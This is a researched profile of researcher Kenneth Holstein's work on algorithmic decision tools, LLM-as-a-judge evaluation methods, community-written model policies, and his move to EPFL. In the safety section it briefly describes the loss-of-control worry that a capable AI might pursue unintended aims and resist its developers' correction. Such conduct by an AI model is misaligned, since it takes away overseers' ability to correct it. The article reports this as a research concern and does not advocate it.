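The interviews suggest how workers' ordinary judgement could have narrowed the gap even if they weren't trying to narrow it. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a blog post about the research, quotes a worker who said that a prison sentence from ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today". If Black parents are more likely to have old criminal records, ignoring those records means that staff investigate fewer Black families. But workers did not consistently narrow the gap, since they also screened in some Black children whom the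 tool alone would have screened out.

A smaller gap is not necessarily fairer, because one group of children could face more danger than another. Judging fairness would require knowing which decisions were right. The original analysis found that the tool alone was more accurate than the workers who used it, at 51.0% against 46.5%, but in the revised data the workers were slightly more accurate, at 50.4% against 48.4%. Stapleton and colleagues withdrew the earlier interpretation and said they could not draw a clear conclusion either way.

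Even a stable figure would have been hard to interpret, because "accurate" here means that the decision matched later reports and foster-care placements. The decision itself affects both. A child whose family the county investigates is more likely to enter foster care, which makes the investigation look correct. Stapleton and colleagues also compare the test to scoring people at "a game they are not actually playing", because workers were trying to judge safety and need.

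The county's objection about the data was specific and justified, and it led to a correction. The county had also commissioned a more favourable evaluation from Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, which Cheng and colleagues cite. That study found that the tool had reduced racial disparities in screening but may have increased disparities in accuracy. A later field experiment in child protection, *Better Together?* (2025), found that giving workers access to a risk score reduced racial disproportionality in investigations of low-risk children. The paper suggests that a low score may prompt workers to compare a Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype.

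These results are compatible with Holstein and his colleagues' finding, because a score can help a worker leave a low-risk family alone even if a rule to investigate every high-scoring family would still widen the gap. People may not always reduce an algorithm's disparities, however. Cheng and colleagues cite a study by Albright in which judges who received a risk score made bail decisions that were more racially unequal than both the algorithm's recommendations and judges' earlier decisions.

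### From proxy labels to the 2023 papers

The lab also came to study the difficulty of defining a right answer. Holstein received a $275,000 grant for 2023 to 2025 from Northwestern University's Center for Advancing Safety of Machine Intelligence and the UL Research Institutes to study AI-assisted decisions in social settings, including social work. *Ground(less) Truth*, a 2023 paper he co-wrote, criticises the common practice of testing human-AI teams on how well they predict recorded labels. It offers a framework for reasoning about the causes that connect those labels to what people are trying to judge. In Allegheny County, for example, a family's chance of being reported a second time depends on the people around the family as well as on the child's safety.

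*A Validity Perspective* (2023), which Holstein also co-wrote, considers whether an agency should build a predictive tool at all. Much previous work had looked for ways to make such tools fit people's values better. This paper puts validity first, roughly whether the tool predicts what its owners say it predicts. If it does not, making its errors more equal will not justify using it.

The lab's research on public services also included people subject to the decisions. *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI Used in Homeless Services* (2023) concerns a system in use that ranks people for scarce housing. The researchers adapted comicboarding, in which participants respond to and help complete comic strips, to cover the different parts of an AI system's design. This let participants criticise and suggest changes to the choices behind the system as well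 as its rankings.

*Zeno* (2023) is a more general tool for developers. A model can do well on average and still fail badly on one kind of input, so Zeno helps developers find such failures and check whether they are systematic.

### Awards

Carnegie Mellon University's profile lists three Best Paper awards from 2023 without naming the winning papers. The validity paper probably won the award at the Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML), since it is the only paper the profile lists from that conference. The profile lists two papers each from CHI, the main HCI conference, and FAccT, the main conference on fairness and accountability in computing. At each of these, either paper could have won, as could one that the profile leaves out.

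| Year | Venue or organisation | Paper or work | Award | Holstein's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2020 | Several conferences | Doctoral papers, not itemised | Five best paper awards or nominations | Author or co-author |
| 2020 | Siebel Scholars | Doctoral studies | Siebel Scholar, class of 2020 | Recipient |
| 2020 | Institute of Education Sciences | Academic work and contributions to education research | Outstanding Predoctoral Fellow | Recipient |
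| 2022 | CMU | *Prototyping Algorithmic Experiences* | Teaching Innovation Award | Teacher |
| 2022 | Grefenstette Tech Ethics Symposium | Poster, title not given | Graduate Student Poster Grand Prize | Probably supervisor, since he was then on the faculty |
| 2023 | SaTML | Probably *A Validity Perspective* | Best Paper | Co-author |
| 2023 | CHI | Possibly the homeless-services paper or *Zeno* | Best Paper | Co-author |
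| 2023 | FAccT | Possibly *Ground(less) Truth* or the study of cross-functional collaboration on fairness | Best Paper | Co-author |

Siebel Scholars' count of five doctoral awards includes nominations, so the number of wins could be lower.

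## Public views on AI risk, research on language models and the move to EPFL, 2023 to 2026

In March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI announced GPT-4, an open letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training language models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with technological risks to humanity, wrote the letter, and the signatories included Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. They wanted outsiders to be able to verify the pause, and governments to impose one if the companies did not act. According to Fortune (2023), the proposal would have let companies keep refining their existing systems. The letter also raised the possibility of superintelligent AI that would gravely endanger civilisation.

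Holstein signed the letter and a day later asked to withdraw his name. According to WIRED's account, which Carnegie Mellon University's profile of him reproduces in part, he did this as scientists began to debate which demands were best. The reporter also mentions people who disliked the letter's focus on long-term risks when ChatGPT and similar systems already posed threats. The only words of Holstein's in that passage are "I find recent developments very exciting," but his name comes in the sentence after this criticism, so a reader could easily take it for his.

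The full article, *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT*, also quotes his worry that "we are very much in a 'move fast and break things' phase" and reports his view that regulators might not be able to keep up. These remarks are about speed and do not show what he thought of superintelligence. Nor does his signature, because people signed the letter for different reasons. Peter Stone, a professor at the University of Texas at Austin, signed although he disagreed with parts of it and was not personally worried about existential dangers.

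There is no known public statement by Holstein on AI risk from 2025 or 2026, though he may have made one in a talk or an interview. His Bluesky posts from January to October 2025 are all reposts. One linked to an article arguing that the Trump administration was using generative AI to automate democratic decision-making, but a repost is weak evidence of his own views. Another announced a memo on how the federal government could help state and local agencies, which already buy AI software, make better decisions about those purchases. The Federation of American Scientists published the memo and has a biography of Holstein on its website, so he probably co-wrote it. If so, the memo is the closest he has come to a policy demand since the letter.

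### What "safety" means in his research

Northwestern's Center for Advancing Safety of Machine Intelligence funded Holstein's work on AI-assisted decisions as safety research, though the work has little to do with superintelligence. Northwestern's project description, which Carnegie Mellon University reproduces, begins with the fact that nobody can predict human behaviour with certainty. It also covers proxy labels, such as a record of whether someone's behaviour was socially harmful. A model trained on such labels learns to predict what earlier observers considered harmful, even where they were wrong.

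Researchers who worry about loss of control fear that a very capable AI system will pursue aims its developers did not intend and resist their attempts to correct it. In the cases Holstein studies, the system may do exactly what its developers asked and be easy to switch off. The harm comes from what they chose to predict, or from an agency reading more into the prediction than it supports. A system that followed instructions more closely would not help, because the agency would need to choose a better label, give the tool a smaller role, or be willing not to build it. The two problems overlap, since developers can also train a very powerful system to pursue a poor substitute for what they want, but someone could work on either one without a firm opinion about the other.

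### Checking an AI judge

Labels cause similar problems when developers evaluate a chatbot's behavior. Paying people to read large numbers of replies is slow and expensive, so many developers use LLM-as-a-judge, in which one large language model rates the outputs of another AI system. The judge's ratings then have to be checked, usually by having several people rate each reply in a sample, combining their ratings into a single "gold label" for that reply, and measuring how closely the judge agrees with it.

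Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, explain why this can mislead. Luke Guerdan was then Holstein's doctoral student, and the other authors include Hanna Wallach, from the fairness survey, and Steven Wu, from the child-welfare studies. They start from the premise that many replies have more than one defensible rating. If a user jokes that their boss is a dinosaur and the chatbot plays along, a rater asked whether the reply is demeaning might find both "yes" and "no" reasonable, but the rating form allows only one answer.

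A person and an AI judge could therefore hold the same view of the reply and still choose different options. They could also choose the same option when one finds the answer obvious and the other thinks it could go either way. The agreement score would count the first case as a failure and the second as a success.

The solution is to let raters mark every answer they consider reasonable, which the paper calls a response set. The difference between the two kinds of rating depends on a probability, β:

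β = P(rater would also accept "demeaning" | rater chose "not demeaning")

In an invented sample of 100 people, 25 choose "demeaning" and 75 choose "not demeaning". If β is 0, all 75 reject "demeaning". If β is 0.2, 15 of them would also have accepted it, so 40 of the 100 consider it a reasonable rating. A company that hides a reply when at least 30% of people would accept "demeaning" would leave this one up based on the forced choices (25%) but hide it based on the response sets (40%).

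To compare a judge with people, the researchers recommend a measure that uses these fuller answers:

disagreement = average over replies of the sum over answers of (judge's share − people's share)²

Here a "share" is the proportion of ratings that include a given answer. Suppose 40% of people accept "demeaning" for a reply and 90% accept "not demeaning". The judge is run ten times on the same reply and accepts "demeaning" in 50% of its runs and "not demeaning" in 80%. The disagreement on that reply is 0.1² + 0.1², or 0.02. It would be 0 if the judge's shares matched the people's.

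Guerdan and colleagues tested the idea on 11 rating tasks, with nine commercial language models as judges. The tasks came from existing collections of human ratings and included judging whether a summary was fluent or consistent with the facts. For each common measure of agreement, the researchers picked the judge that scored best, then used it to decide which outputs to suppress and to estimate how many outputs had some property, such as toxicity. A developer might make such an estimate when testing how often an attack makes a chatbot misbehave. Judges chosen using forced-choice ratings performed as much as 31% worse than those chosen using response sets.

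In one task, models rated the fluency of summaries. A forced-choice measure favoured GPT-3.5 Turbo, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the best estimate of how many summaries were fluent. According to Guerdan and colleagues, picking the wrong judge added 28 percentage points to the error in that estimate. The models also resolved doubtful cases very differently, with β ranging from about 0.1 to 0.53 on the same task.

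In a separate analysis of toxicity in an early version of the paper, raising β from 0 to 0.05 doubled the estimated share of toxic outputs. A toxicity rate based on forced choices may therefore partly reflect how raters break ties.

The main weakness of the experiments is that nobody had collected response sets from the human raters, only forced choices. The researchers therefore calculated results for a range of values of β, using the values they had measured in the models as a guide. They also assumed that β was the same for every item in a task, although some replies are surely more ambiguous than others. So the loss can reach 31% under plausible assumptions, but the typical loss may be much smaller. This objection applies less to the fluency result, which appeared even when the researchers set people's β to 0 and the mismatch came entirely from the models.

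The easiest remedy is to write better instructions, for example by adding a clearly defined "Maybe" or "Tie" option. Where that is impossible, developers can ask for response sets, although people may need more time to give them. Developers who already have many forced-choice ratings can still use them. In the experiments, collecting both kinds of rating for just 100 items worked almost as well as having response sets for every item. The method covers only ratings with a fixed set of options, so it would not help with a judge that scores factual accuracy from 1 to 100.

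The models in these experiments are several generations old. Newer judges may make fewer plain mistakes, but two careful raters can still resolve an ambiguous case differently, and developers still often rely on simple agreement. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) examined 21 judge models from nine providers, using about 541,000 judgements, and criticised simple agreement for a different reason, that it does not correct for chance. If 90% of a chatbot's replies are harmless, a judge that calls every reply harmless will agree with people 90% of the time. But correcting for chance would not solve the problem of ambiguous replies. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure that makes this correction, was among the forced-choice measures that led Guerdan and colleagues to select worse judges.

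### When the raters are the wrong people

Even careful ratings can be misleading if the raters differ from the people who will use the system. Holstein and Guerdan addressed this problem in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), with funding from the US standards agency NIST and CMU. In their method, a language model rates replies as if it were a particular kind of person, called a persona. The method allows for the likelihood that the model will imitate some people badly.

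"Doubly robust" is a statistical term for an estimate that has two chances of being right. In its general form:

estimate = average predicted rating over all users + weighted average of (actual rating − predicted rating) over the raters

In a hypothetical example, half of a chatbot's users are under 40 and half are over. Eighty per cent of the younger users and 50% of the older ones approve of its replies, so the true approval rate is 65%. The developer has recruited 80 younger raters and 20 older ones, and their unweighted average is 74%. The personas predict 80% approval among younger users and 70% among older ones, which averages 75% and is no closer to the true rate.

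The personas' predictions match the real ratings for the younger group but are 20 percentage points too high for the older one. The developer weights the older raters to represent half of the users, so the correction is 10 points, which lowers the estimate to the true 65%. If the personas had been accurate, the estimate would have been right even with the wrong weights, because there would have been no error to correct. The method offers no such protection if both are wrong. A group with no raters is therefore a serious problem, because nobody can check the personas' predictions for it.

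### Letting communities and experts write the rules

Several of the lab's recent projects let people outside AI companies help decide how models behave. In 2024 the lab published *Wikibench*, a system that lets Wikipedia's community put together the data used to evaluate AI on the site. Holstein's publication list on csauthors.net also includes four projects from 2024 and 2025 on writing rules for communities or language models.

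One of these, *Policy Maps*, addresses the gap between general rules and the specific situations a model has to handle. A post about the paper that Holstein reposted gives the example of a company that wants its model to be helpful and polite. That rule doesn't settle whether the model should offer unsolicited financial advice when a user mentions stocks. The post compares relying on such rules to driving on an unfamiliar road with a general driver's manual when you need a map.

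*PolicyCraft* applies a similar idea to a community's own rules. Members discuss a proposed policy by working through particular cases. *Botender* uses this approach to help members design an AI agent together, such as a bot that answers questions in an online group. It gives them "case-based provocations", which are examples meant to start an argument about what the agent should do. Suppose a group for new parents wants its bot to be reassuring. When members consider an example in which a parent describes a baby's high fever, they would see that they also need a rule about when the bot should tell people to call a doctor instead of reassuring them. *PolicyPad* is for groups drafting policies for a language model, and treats a policy as a prototype to try out and revise.

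Holstein's doctoral work gives good reason to expect cases to help. Teachers liked the label for careless errors until they saw it over a student's head. People who write rules for a chatbot may likewise find out what they want only when they see what a rule would do.

But a striking example can lead a group to write a rule that works badly in ordinary cases, and the members with the most free time may win most of the arguments. The model may also not follow the rule, so the group still needs a way to check the bot's behaviour. If the group uses an AI judge, it will run into the problems described above, especially where members disagree about what the rule means.

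### The move to EPFL

The ETH Board announced Holstein's appointment on 5 March 2026 in *19 new professors appointed at ETH Zurich and EPFL*. The board, which governs both universities, had appointed him at its meeting of 4 and 5 March at the request of EPFL's president, Anna Fontcuberta i Morral. Holstein was one of two newcomers among the seven EPFL professors in the announcement. The other five already worked there and were promoted.

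The board describes his research as strongly applied in the learning sciences and expects him to enrich work at EPFL on AI, education, statistics and machine learning. That description fits his whole career better than his latest papers. His csauthors.net list has 21 titles from 2025. None of them mentions schools, teachers or tutors, and most concern how people design, evaluate or govern AI systems, including generative ones.

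His exact start date at EPFL is unclear. The ETH Board gave no date and described him as still at CMU in early March. He now has a course at EPFL, CS-213, an introduction to human-computer interaction. His EPFL page also lists four current doctoral students. Janne Rotter and Holly Vuarnoz are each attached to both EPFL and ETH Zurich, Hayden Stec is spending a semester in the group, and Tzu-Sheng Kuo is at CMU. Five of his other students finished their doctorates in 2026, which meant much of the Pittsburgh group was leaving at about the same time he was.

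Kuo is the clearest sign of a continuing tie to CMU, since professors who move often keep supervising students at their former university. Some profiles still present Holstein as CMU faculty, including the University of Pittsburgh's *Kenneth Holstein, PhD* and the Federation of American Scientists' biography, which lists him as director of the CoALA Lab at CMU. Neither profile has a date, and both may be outdated. His EPFL page does not mention a CMU post or use the CoALA name, so it is unclear whether he has kept either.
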